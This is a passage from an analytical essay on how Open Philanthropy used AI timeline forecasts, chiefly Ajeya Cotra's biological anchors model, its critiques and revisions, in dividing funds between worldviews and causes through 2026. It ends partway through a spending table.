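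Karnofsky gave far more weight to discussions with three friends who worked in machine learning (Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt). They and three other researchers were drafting a list of "core open problems", types of human reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. It was not clear that the list was long. Several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, might be enough. The group's views together suggested a chance of 10% or more.

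This is thin evidence for a major decision, and Karnofsky acknowledged its limits. The three friends were early in their careers and did not represent the field. The conversations were undocumented, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. He also thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the overconfident AI forecasts of an earlier generation.

He did argue that his figure was more than a refusal to rule something out. A longer list of open problems or more sceptical advisers would have lowered it. He gave 5% or less to some other developments that might sound equally likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. Still, "at least 10%" is only a minimum, so someone who accepts it could put the probability at 12% or 60%, and those beliefs would justify very different amounts of spending.

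### A team for debatable beliefs

In early 2019, Karnofsky announced a function "tentatively called 'worldview investigations'" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Its staff would identify debatable beliefs that strongly affected which causes Open Philanthropy favoured, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His one example was his own belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036.

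Nick Beckstead led the work at first, and it was a major priority for newly hired research analysts. Karnofsky hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two important beliefs by 2020. He would have seen it as a major benefit if the work changed the minds of his staff or of people who disagreed with them.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, came out in July 2020. Cotra (2020) warned that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share its charts widely on social media. The project grew out of discussions with Amodei and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. The draft was more explicit than Karnofsky's reasoning but not wholly independent of it, because Amodei had also helped shape the 2016 estimate.

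### What Cotra measured

Cotra replaced the question of when transformative AI will arrive with two that are easier to quantify: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that her approach treats computation as the main bottleneck to progress.

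The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The most demanding training run of 2019 took about 10^23 FLOP and produced AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra counted a model as "transformative" only if it would raise the rate of economic growth tenfold, so that the economy doubled in about four years.

She began with the human brain, which we know can do science and most other valuable work. She took from her colleague Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power that a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Her central estimate for the whole brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, or one to ten operations per second for each synapse. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.

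That is the computation needed to *run* the model. Training it takes much more, and nobody knew how much more. Cotra made six estimates, three based on the size of the human brain and three on other biological quantities, and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
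| Neural network, short horizon | Brain size, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Information in human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain size, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain size, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
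| None of these | More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

The medians run from 10^28 to 10^41, a factor of ten trillion. The probabilities are judgements, and Cotra said they depended on intuitions that may differ from person to person.

### One anchor from start to finish

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain does 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time, only ten times as much as the AlphaStar run.

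Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27 FLOP. AI models need far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes to read the text OpenAI had used to train its language model GPT-3. Babies may also start with useful expectations that evolution supplied, such as a sense of what faces look like. A brief investigation by Christiano had also found that human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

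She then adjusted for the fact that nobody had built such a system. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. If ten or a hundred times as much computation were enough to transform the economy, some rich company would probably have bought it already. Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This raised the lifetime median to about 10^28 FLOP. It also eliminated about 30% of the probability in the original lifetime distribution, which is one reason she gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

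If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which is an optimistic assumption, 10^28 FLOP would have cost $100 billion. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, roughly 3,000 times the world's annual output. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the price of computation falls.

### The upper end

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor over that period was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have done 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

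She thought it about 90% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was much more capable than the jellyfish-like animals that evolution started with. Natural selection is also wasteful, since it works with noisy signals and far larger populations than an engineer would choose.

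The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution optimized a compact set of instructions for building a brain, rather than the whole brain. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. A model with that many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would need much less training data than a brain-sized network with hundreds of trillions. Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a compact design. She calculated that if they could, training a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost less than $3 million, but researchers had tried to build models that learn this way without much success.

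### Why the length of feedback matters

Cotra gave the three neural-network hypotheses a combined 65% of the probability. They differ only in *effective horizon length*, Cotra's term for how much experience a model needs before a training signal can show whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal after every word, while one that learns to run a company might have to act for years before anyone could judge the result.

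Cotra's formula for the cost of training is

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples it needs, and she estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8.

She applied this to the video-game learner. It takes a person hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she set H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10^11 and P = 3 × 10^9. Such a model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, so training it takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million in 2020. The same training would cost about $56,000 if one second of play were enough to judge the model, and about $1.75 trillion if it took a year.

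Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably gave us that ability by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take months or years of experience to see which of two models learns better.

There are several ways around this. Human trainers can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long plans. Skills from short problems may also carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Cotra considered the medium horizon most likely because she expected some combination of these approaches to work, though perhaps not well enough to bring the horizon down to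 seconds.

### From computation to dates

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast hardware prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two and a half years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She assumed better algorithms would halve the computation required every three years under the short-horizon hypothesis and every three and a half years under the lifetime anchor.

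Under the lifetime anchor, the median requirement would fall from 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to about 1.4 × 10^27 by 2030. The largest training budget would then be about $4 billion, so the run would be affordable if a dollar bought 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP, 3.5 times as much as in 2020. Hardware prices would only have to halve every five and a half years to reach that level. At the same budget and prices, the compute would fall short of the medium-horizon median by a factor of about 20 million without better algorithms.

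Cotra repeated this for every hypothesis and every year, then weighted the results to produce her distribution. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised it as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Half of the remaining 20% comes from the "none of these" row, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even evolution's computation was not enough. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, reports that the model gave about 46% by 2050 and that her own overall median was 2050.

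The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected much less spending than she did. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while her estimate for 2025 was $1 billion.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from about 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a commenter asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think it meant we were safe until 2040.

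These probabilities imply that the danger is concentrated in the 2030s. The chance of arrival averages 3.5 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2040, and one point a year in the following decade.

Cotra now had a lower bar for what counted as transformative. She found it more plausible that short-horizon training would be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected. The median requirement under the short horizon is about 3,000 times lower than under the medium one, so even a partial shift towards short horizons brings the forecast forward by years. She also listed reasons for delay, including regulation, the huge investment needed for large training runs, and the difficulty of turning an AI's abilities into economic growth.

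Part of the ten-year change came from asking about an easier milestone, so it overstates how much Cotra learned about the speed of progress. Her numbers were also less stable than they look in a chart. She wrote that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" around the 2020 values, and that she would have given meaningfully different answers on a different day or under a different framing.

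### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model had no term for AI that helps to improve AI. Davidson added one in 2023, in a compute-centric model of how quickly AI could take off. If AI systems can do part of the research that makes training cheaper, progress speeds up before anyone has built a fully transformative system, and the resulting systems can do still more of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

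Cotra and Davidson reached similar medians, 2040 and 2043. Cotra revised her judgement about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and what would count as transformative, while Davidson changed the structure of the model. But he built on her framework and shared her low estimate of algorithmic progress, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would have been.

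### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as an engineer who could not have built an aeroplane at any price in 1900 could have built one in 1920. He also thought AI would come sooner, because if existing methods would produce it only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

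In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of the critique was directed at assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that Cotra had explicitly not made. He called the method the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his own timelines, meaning the biggest input that did not require him to defer to someone else's judgement. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of.

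He acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found, but argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method helps to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive, even if it cannot identify the year. This more modest claim answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism of the anchors. A new paradigm would make AI cheaper than the anchors suggest, so they can still provide an upper limit on when it arrives.

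The defence also makes the evolution anchor more important, since it is the natural candidate for an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises a problem with using it this way. Someone who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate brains and enough of their environment for intelligence to be useful. Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems. She granted that it was less clear in this case that the model would need more computation than its environment, but still thought it likely. If she was wrong, the anchor's 10^41 FLOP is too low to be a safe upper limit.

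The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's forecast came largely from Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing. If that decline continues long enough, any finite amount of computation becomes affordable, however absurd the anchor. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from this one. Nostalgebraist also made what turned out to be a more important point by noting how little research supported the forecast of algorithmic progress.

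David Roodman, who reviewed a version of the draft in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Cotra assumed that one of her competing hypotheses was roughly right and weighted each by its probability. The forum discussion of his review mentions an alternative, which is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement of the same quantity and give more weight to the more precise ones.

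The choice of method can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose two equally precise estimates centre on 10^28 and 10^34 FLOP. A mixture keeps a peak near each, which leaves a real chance of early arrival. Combining them as measurements gives one peak near 10^31 and makes both extremes unlikely. Mixing seems more reasonable here, because the anchors are competing hypotheses about what training requires, and averaging two of them gives an answer that nobody believes. But mixing makes the forecast depend directly on probabilities that Cotra chose by judgement.

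### How the forecast held up

By 2026, several of Cotra's inputs could be checked. John Crox had done this for Davidson's model in 2025, using data from Epoch AI, and most of his findings also apply to Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and hardware prices, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. Their serious error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, when it rose by about 200%.

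Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 1/44 as much, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet.

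The adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction, but it explains only part of the error. Even without it, Cotra's estimate would have been far below 200%, because halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which accounts for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The middle of Cotra's anchors is about twelve factors of ten above GPT-3. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

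The anchors mattered less than the argument over them suggested. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizon refuted, but the evidence it cites doesn't show this. METR's tests show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours. Those tests measure how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback in training. A model that learned from short-horizon feedback might still complete long tasks, which is one of the possibilities she listed.

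Yudkowsky's new paradigm had not appeared by the time of the retrospective, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected. But he was right that there were several ways for AI to arrive before 2050 and that her median did not reflect them all. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had identified a cause in an earlier review. Cotra had used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, which made her final distribution too narrow. A range of values would have shown how much the date depended on the input she had studied least.

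Astral Codex Ten describes the forecasts discussed in 2026 as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. This is an informal impression of one debate, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many experts still expect a date around 2050. It also concerns artificial general intelligence, which is not quite what Karnofsky and Cotra forecast.

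Cotra's 2020 median lies just beyond that range. Her 2022 median of 2040 and Davidson's 2043 fall near its late end. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% by 2036 is compatible with the whole range, since it conflicts only with the view that transformative AI by that date is very unlikely. None of the forecast dates has passed yet. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Cotra's 2020 model will have assigned that outcome a probability below 10%. That would be a poor result, though a foundation that had acted on the whole distribution, not just the median, would have had some reason to prepare.

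## Were timeline views treated as worldviews or as inputs?

In the opening example, the foundation could give Nora and Felix separate budgets or average their forecasts into one estimate. Open Philanthropy faced the same choice over AI timelines. Up to 2022, it mostly used them as inputs when deciding how much money longtermists should get and what they should spend it on. The main complication is that a footnote in its 2018 standard for near-term giving may have allowed staff to leave transformative AI out of their estimates even if they expected it soon.

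Three tests help to tell a worldview from an input:

- The budget test: did anyone control a share of the capital because of when they expected transformative AI?
- The standard test: did any group of grants have a measure of success that took a particular timeline for granted?
- The protection test: did a timeline view keep its money when a rival view had more at stake or more support?

The animal-inclusive view passes all three tests. Karnofsky expected farm animal welfare to get a substantial allocation, its staff would use a metric that counts animals, and longtermists could not take all the money by pointing to the number of people who might live in the future. The price of a malaria net passes none of the tests. It affects how much good a grant does, but nobody sets money aside for a particular view about the price.

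### Missing from the list

Karnofsky's 2018 list of worldviews doesn't separate people who expect transformative AI soon from people who don't. He left the list open, and he mentioned in Open Philanthropy's update that staff had also considered dividing money between "sequence" and "cluster" thinking. A sequence thinker follows one chain of reasoning to its conclusion, while a cluster thinker weighs several perspectives and limits the influence of each. Karnofsky didn't suggest dividing money between AI forecasts.

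He also said that research on population ethics, the possible size of future civilisation and the moral status of animals would help staff decide how much credence each worldview deserved. He did not include AI timelines here either, although a year later they were his only example of a belief that needed investigation.

The candidates had not changed much by 2021, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Cotra for the 80,000 Hours Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Wiblin asked which worldview came closest to joining the existing three. Cotra said she was personally attracted to two, economic growth and improving civic institutions. She could seriously imagine including economic growth, but thought civic institutions probably didn't belong.

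These omissions are weak evidence by themselves, because Karnofsky wrote about "our views on transformative artificial intelligence" as if the staff agreed, and people who agree don't need separate budgets. Stronger evidence is that his reasons for separate budgets fit timelines badly. He imagined people with different fundamental values making a bargain in ignorance, and he specified that their differences were "not just different opinions" of the kind that perfect information would settle. Nora and Felix do have different opinions of that kind. If transformative AI hasn't arrived in thirty years, Nora will have good reason to think she was wrong.

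Timeline views fit his expected-value argument better, since it treats worldviews as rival guesses about how to do the most good. A funder could include "AI soon" and "AI late" among the guesses and spread its money across them. But the funder would do this only because spreading the money maximised its estimate of the total good. If the estimate changed, it would stop, and neither guess would have a protected share of the money.

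Karnofsky thought ordinary averaging was the right way to handle uncertainty about whether chickens are conscious. When a technology will arrive seems at least as factual a question, which suggests averaging over AI timelines too. This is an inference, because he didn't extend the rule to AI himself.

### An unusually good moment for longtermists

Timelines appear in the 2018 update's case for giving longtermists a large share. Karnofsky argued that if the foundation's views on transformative AI were correct, the present was "something of an outlier" in its opportunities to influence the long-run future, and he connected this to fairness agreements.

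Suppose a longtermist and a near-termist had to agree on how to split funding before knowing which century they would live in. The longtermist would ask for more money in a century that might decide the whole future, and accept less in an ordinary one. If transformative AI is likely to arrive within decades, ours looks like a decisive century, so a funder that honours this hypothetical agreement should put more money in the longtermist bucket.

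In this argument, a belief about AI is evidence about which kind of century we are in. Suppose, for illustration, that the two agents had agreed to give the longtermist 70% of the money in a decisive century and 40% in an ordinary one. A funder who is 20% confident that AI makes this century decisive might weight the two shares by those odds and give longtermists 46%. At 80% confidence, it would give them 64%. In both cases the share belongs to longtermists, and people with short timelines have no claim of their own. If AI came to look remote, the extra money would go back to the near-termists, so the belief fails the protection test.

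Karnofsky had other reasons besides AI for the extra money. He thought that few other philanthropists funded this work, and that there were also more general arguments that the present is unusually influential. He didn't publish what the longtermist share would have been without AI, so it is unclear how much of his "at least 50%" depended on AI.

Cotra told Wiblin that if Open Philanthropy learned that the biggest threat to humanity was an asteroid with a one in ten million chance of killing everyone, it would feel unfair for longtermists to keep a third of the money. For the same reason, she said, staff could agree now that longtermists would get more if AI risk turned out to be larger or more tractable than they thought. Such an agreement would make research on AI directly relevant to the division of capital. Cotra presented it as an option, not as a rule Open Philanthropy had adopted.

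Cotra's main worry was which starting point to use, because whether today's opportunities are surprisingly good depends on what the agents expected beforehand. One option was to imagine a deal in the 1800s, when philanthropy was becoming a serious force. Another was to imagine one at the beginning of the universe. A longtermist bargaining then would trade away almost all influence in small universes for influence in the largest possible one, and might therefore deserve less money in ours. Cotra preferred to use what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected around 2010. Wiblin found it arbitrary to privilege the opinions of one organisation's staff in one year, and Cotra didn't consider any of the options decisive.

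This made her reluctant to rely heavily on fairness agreements, and she suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should follow them. Even a complete change of mind about AI could then move no more than a quarter of the money through these agreements. This was only her rough personal proposal, though, and a forecast could still affect the rest of the money by changing how much seemed to be at stake under longtermism.

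### The near-termist exclusion

Karnofsky suggested that near-termists might judge a grant by how much good per dollar someone could, in principle, observe within about 50 years. In a footnote, he added the condition "barring sufficiently radical societal transformations".

The condition matters because the 50-year limit doesn't exclude AI. Fifty years from 2018 is 2068, and Cotra's model later put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. By that forecast, the near-termist staff's 50-year period would probably include a change as large as the industrial revolution.

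Suppose a clean-air law would save 1,000 lives a year for 40 years, or 40,000 in total. Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make the law redundant after ten years, so she expects it to save 25,000. Felix puts that chance at 5% and expects 38,500. For the same money, malaria nets would save 30,000 lives within a few years, so Nora prefers the nets and Felix prefers the law. If both leave radical transformations out of the estimate, they agree that the law would save 40,000 lives, and they fund it.

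Nora has kept her forecast and agreed only to judge the law by what it would do in a world without transformative AI. Near-termist staff could set AI aside in the same way, without disputing when it will arrive. They would then have a budget to spend by a standard based on the world that someone with very long timelines expects. The long-timeline view would thus come close, indirectly, to passing the first two tests.

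But Karnofsky's example was about population, not AI. He wrote that one might ignore the possibility of a grant affecting a massive number of people if the population grew far beyond current projections. This suggests a narrower rule, under which staff ignore only extra benefits that depend on a transformed society. Nora's discount is a loss of benefits, so the narrower rule would not remove it, and she would still prefer the nets.

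The two readings also differ on catastrophes. Karnofsky wrote in the update that it was "a distinct possibility" that near-termist, human-centric grounds alone could justify some work on catastrophic risks. That work would have to prevent enough deaths among people living now to justify its cost. The foundation's 2018 benchmark for longtermist spending, technology for fast vaccines and treatments, came to about $35,000 per death averted, while GiveWell's charities save a life for around $5,000. A project would need to be about seven times as cost-effective as the benchmark to match those charities. Some might be, since Karnofsky expected most longtermist grants to beat the benchmark.

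Near-termists need a view on when AI will arrive to estimate the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, but not to estimate the value of preventing a pandemic. Under the broad reading of the footnote, they would have to leave out an AI catastrophe because it would be a radical transformation. That exclusion is hard to defend in a standard based on observable good, since the deaths of billions of people would be plainly observable. Under the narrow reading, the deaths count, and the probability of AI arriving within 50 years becomes an ordinary part of the estimate.

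Nora and Felix might not differ much on that probability. She is almost certain that transformative AI will arrive within 50 years, and he might put 60% on it. Both think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so she puts the risk over the period at about 10% and he puts it at 6%. They differ tenfold again only when they assess a particular research programme, whose results apply to systems built within a few years.

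Karnofsky also suggested another version of near-termism that would count benefits to future generations but cap them at roughly 10 to 100 times the number of people alive. If every future person under the cap counted as much as a life saved today, the pandemic benchmark would cost between $350 and $3,500 per life, less than malaria nets. Much catastrophic-risk work might then qualify as near-termist, and any estimate for AI would again need a date.

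The narrow reading is closer to the footnote's wording, and it is the only one that fits comfortably with Karnofsky's remark about catastrophic risks if that remark covered AI. So the exclusion was probably not a general permission to ignore AI. The "straightforward charity" bucket offered firmer protection, because Karnofsky's reasons for it hold whether AI is five years away or fifty, and even someone with Nora's timeline could accept them.

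Cotra's 2021 description of her near-termist colleagues also had little to do with AI timelines. They cared about future generations in a common-sense way, and had funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate the disease. They differed from the longtermists because they didn't want one philosophical argument to crowd out every other goal, and because they doubted how much anyone could do about existential risk or learn from trying.

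### What the word "worldview" shows

Open Philanthropy also used the word "worldview" for research on factual questions. Carlsmith's Worldview Investigations team studied whether AI would come soon, and in 2023 the foundation ran an essay contest called "AI Worldviews", with a question on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. These names could suggest that staff saw a timeline as a full worldview, one that should get its own share of funding.

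Cotra explained the term "worldview investigation" differently, as research that helped Open Philanthropy decide how much money to put behind each worldview or, occasionally, which strategy to follow within one. The question didn't have to be a worldview itself. She called AI timelines "basically the most urgent question on a list of empirical questions" that could affect the budget.

Cotra's work on the size of the future shows how an empirical question could be an input to a worldview. The case for longtermism is much stronger if humanity can spread beyond Earth and become hard to wipe out, so she examined whether this was possible. She concluded that it was easier to argue that computers could be sent to other stars than that living people could, since people would need enormous ships and suitable planets. Wiblin suggested that if the chance of success was about 50%, doubts about space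 travel would only halve the expected value of the far future, and Cotra agreed.

Cotra found a potentially larger discount in the simulation argument, the idea that we may be living in a simulation run by a later civilisation. If such a civilisation spent 0.1% of its resources simulating times like ours, what we think of as the future would be worth at most 1,000 times what we think of as the present. She didn't trust this line of reasoning enough to finish the project. In each case, a factual answer would raise or lower the stakes under longtermism, and she didn't propose a separate budget for those who expect space travel.

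The label therefore shows little about how money was allocated, though it does show that staff considered timelines important, debatable and hard to check, qualities Karnofsky had associated with worldviews. The contest fits the input interpretation better, because a funder has more reason to pay outsiders for arguments about timelines if it intends to act on a new answer than if each side will keep its budget regardless.

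### AI and biosecurity

Cotra gave Wiblin the clearest account of why the foundation wanted a timeline. The expected date of powerful AI affected how much to spend on AI risk compared with other longtermist goals. It also "potentially" affected how to divide funding between longtermists and near-termists, because it affected how urgent longtermism was. It mattered for tactics too, since some grants take longer than others to produce results.

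The first of these uses has the best support. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate had already helped make AI a priority. Cotra said that by early 2019 the foundation was planning a large expansion and wanted to know which worldviews and focus areas should get most of it, while relying less on Karnofsky's earlier conversations. This explains why Open Philanthropy paid for her research, but it doesn't establish that the results changed a budget.

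Before researching her report, Cotra guessed that there was a 20% or 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Afterwards her estimate was between 12% and 15%, though several colleagues' best guesses were higher. If AI funding had followed her probability in strict proportion, it would have been cut by between a quarter and a half. But a foundation that used only the 2036 probability would have missed that she came away more worried. She had thought of AI as something like a pandemic, a sudden event that might or might not happen, and now saw it as an "onrushing tide" that would change the world well before it became fully transformative.

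The split between AI and biosecurity came from diminishing returns, not from a bargain between people with different timelines. Cotra said staff thought that AI was probably the bigger problem, but that the last dollar spent on it would do less good than the best alternative in biosecurity. There was also a separate case for biosecurity. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that if he had to guess how humanity would be wiped out in the next 50 years, a major pandemic would be one of his top guesses.

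A longer AI timeline would still have tended to help biosecurity, because it would have made AI grants less valuable by comparison. But the timeline would have been an input to that comparison. Felix would not have been entitled to the biosecurity budget, and if AI grants improved enough to beat biosecurity grants at the margin, he would have had no grounds to object.

### The last longtermist dollar

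Open Philanthropy tried to find that margin for longtermism as a whole with its "last dollar" estimates. Cotra told Wiblin that the project began with the question of whether longtermists could spend all of the foundation's money well. Staff were already more confident that near-termists could.

The benchmark was still faster responses to new pathogens, and by 2021 its estimated cost was about $200 trillion per world saved, down from $245 trillion in 2018. The 2021 figure is equivalent to spending $20 billion to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra regarded it as conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time.

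Using a pandemic programme as the benchmark lets two people with different timelines apply the same standard, because the benchmark doesn't depend heavily on when AI arrives. Their forecasts are inputs to the estimates they compare with it. Suppose a $10 million AI safety programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one in two million if transformative AI arrived in the right period. Nora gives that a 50% chance, so she estimates that the programme costs $40 trillion per world saved, and it easily passes. Felix gives it 5%, gets $400 trillion, and rejects the programme.

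The figure was less useful for choosing between AI grants. It was a conservative estimate of how much good longtermists could do with a very large sum. A funder deciding which grants to refuse needs to know how good the best alternative really is, and a low estimate will let too many grants through. Staff also probably didn't put many AI grants through a calculation like Nora's. Cotra said that longtermists used quantitative estimates far less than near-termists did, partly because so few people worked on longtermist causes that most of the effort went into finding and persuading potential grantees.

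By then the foundation was also moving away from three large worldviews. Cotra described a possible system of 10 or 20 smaller buckets, in which staff would estimate cost-effectiveness and consider how speculative the work was, how soon they could learn from it, and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Vaccine manufacturing did well on these measures. Paying unproven people to study machine learning, in the hope that they would go on to do AI safety research, did worse, and staff were more comfortable with such grants if the estimated benefits were higher. Doubts about an AI forecast could therefore count against a grant twice, by lowering its estimated benefits and by raising the level of benefits staff looked for.

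### Spending now or later

After 2018 each bucket had its own test for whether to make a grant or save the money. Longtermists always considered saving a serious option. Cotra said they thought the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, so they would rather save money for a later chance to protect that future than spend it on people alive today. An AI grant had to compete with other longtermist grants and with saving the money, but not with grants for malaria nets.

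Timelines affect the value of waiting more directly than almost anything else. Suppose that investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, that AI safety research always costs the same, and that funding it is useless once transformative AI has arrived. Waiting ten years multiplies the budget by about 1.6, which is worthwhile if the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time is below 39%. Nora puts the chance well above that, so she spends now, while Felix probably puts it well below, so he waits.

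Cotra's estimate of 12% to 15% by 2036 would also favour waiting in this simple calculation. But the calculation leaves out that when hardly anyone works on a problem, early grants can train the people who will use later money well. In favour of waiting, Cotra expected AI systems to fail in visible but limited ways before they became truly dangerous, and thought this would probably bring in more people whom Open Philanthropy could fund.

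She agreed with Wiblin that if transformative AI was a century away, the foundation might leave the problem to a later generation. Her answer documents reasoning about timing, but it doesn't set a spending schedule. In 2018 Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more. A peak around 2030 was compatible with Cotra's later forecast, which put most of the probability after 2036, but it would have been dangerously late for Nora. We can only infer whether anyone chose that pace because of an AI timeline. The foundation said it was going slowly because a cause's budget is much easier to raise than to cut.

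## How did spending on AI and other catastrophic risks change after 2022?

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. The first reason it gave for the urgency was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years.

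The decision to spend more on catastrophic risks came out of a review that began in late 2022, after a stock-market fall and a fraud, neither of which was related to AI timelines. For the next two years, a shortage of grantmakers limited spending.

### What the yearly figures cover

The $46 million in 2024 grants reported in the Coefficient Giving letter covers only technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. The September post's figure for the same year is $168 million because it also includes security, such as protecting AI models from theft, and fieldbuilding, which recruits and trains people. Neither figure is labeled as including AI policy, so both may leave out grants for work on laws and regulation.

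*Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger) reported spending of over $400 million across all causes in 2021. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger) reported over $650 million for 2022, and *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) reported over $750 million for 2023. In the table, amounts are in millions of dollars and dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | All causes | Technical AI safety only | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Catastrophic-risk bucket |
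|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 400 | – | – | – | – |
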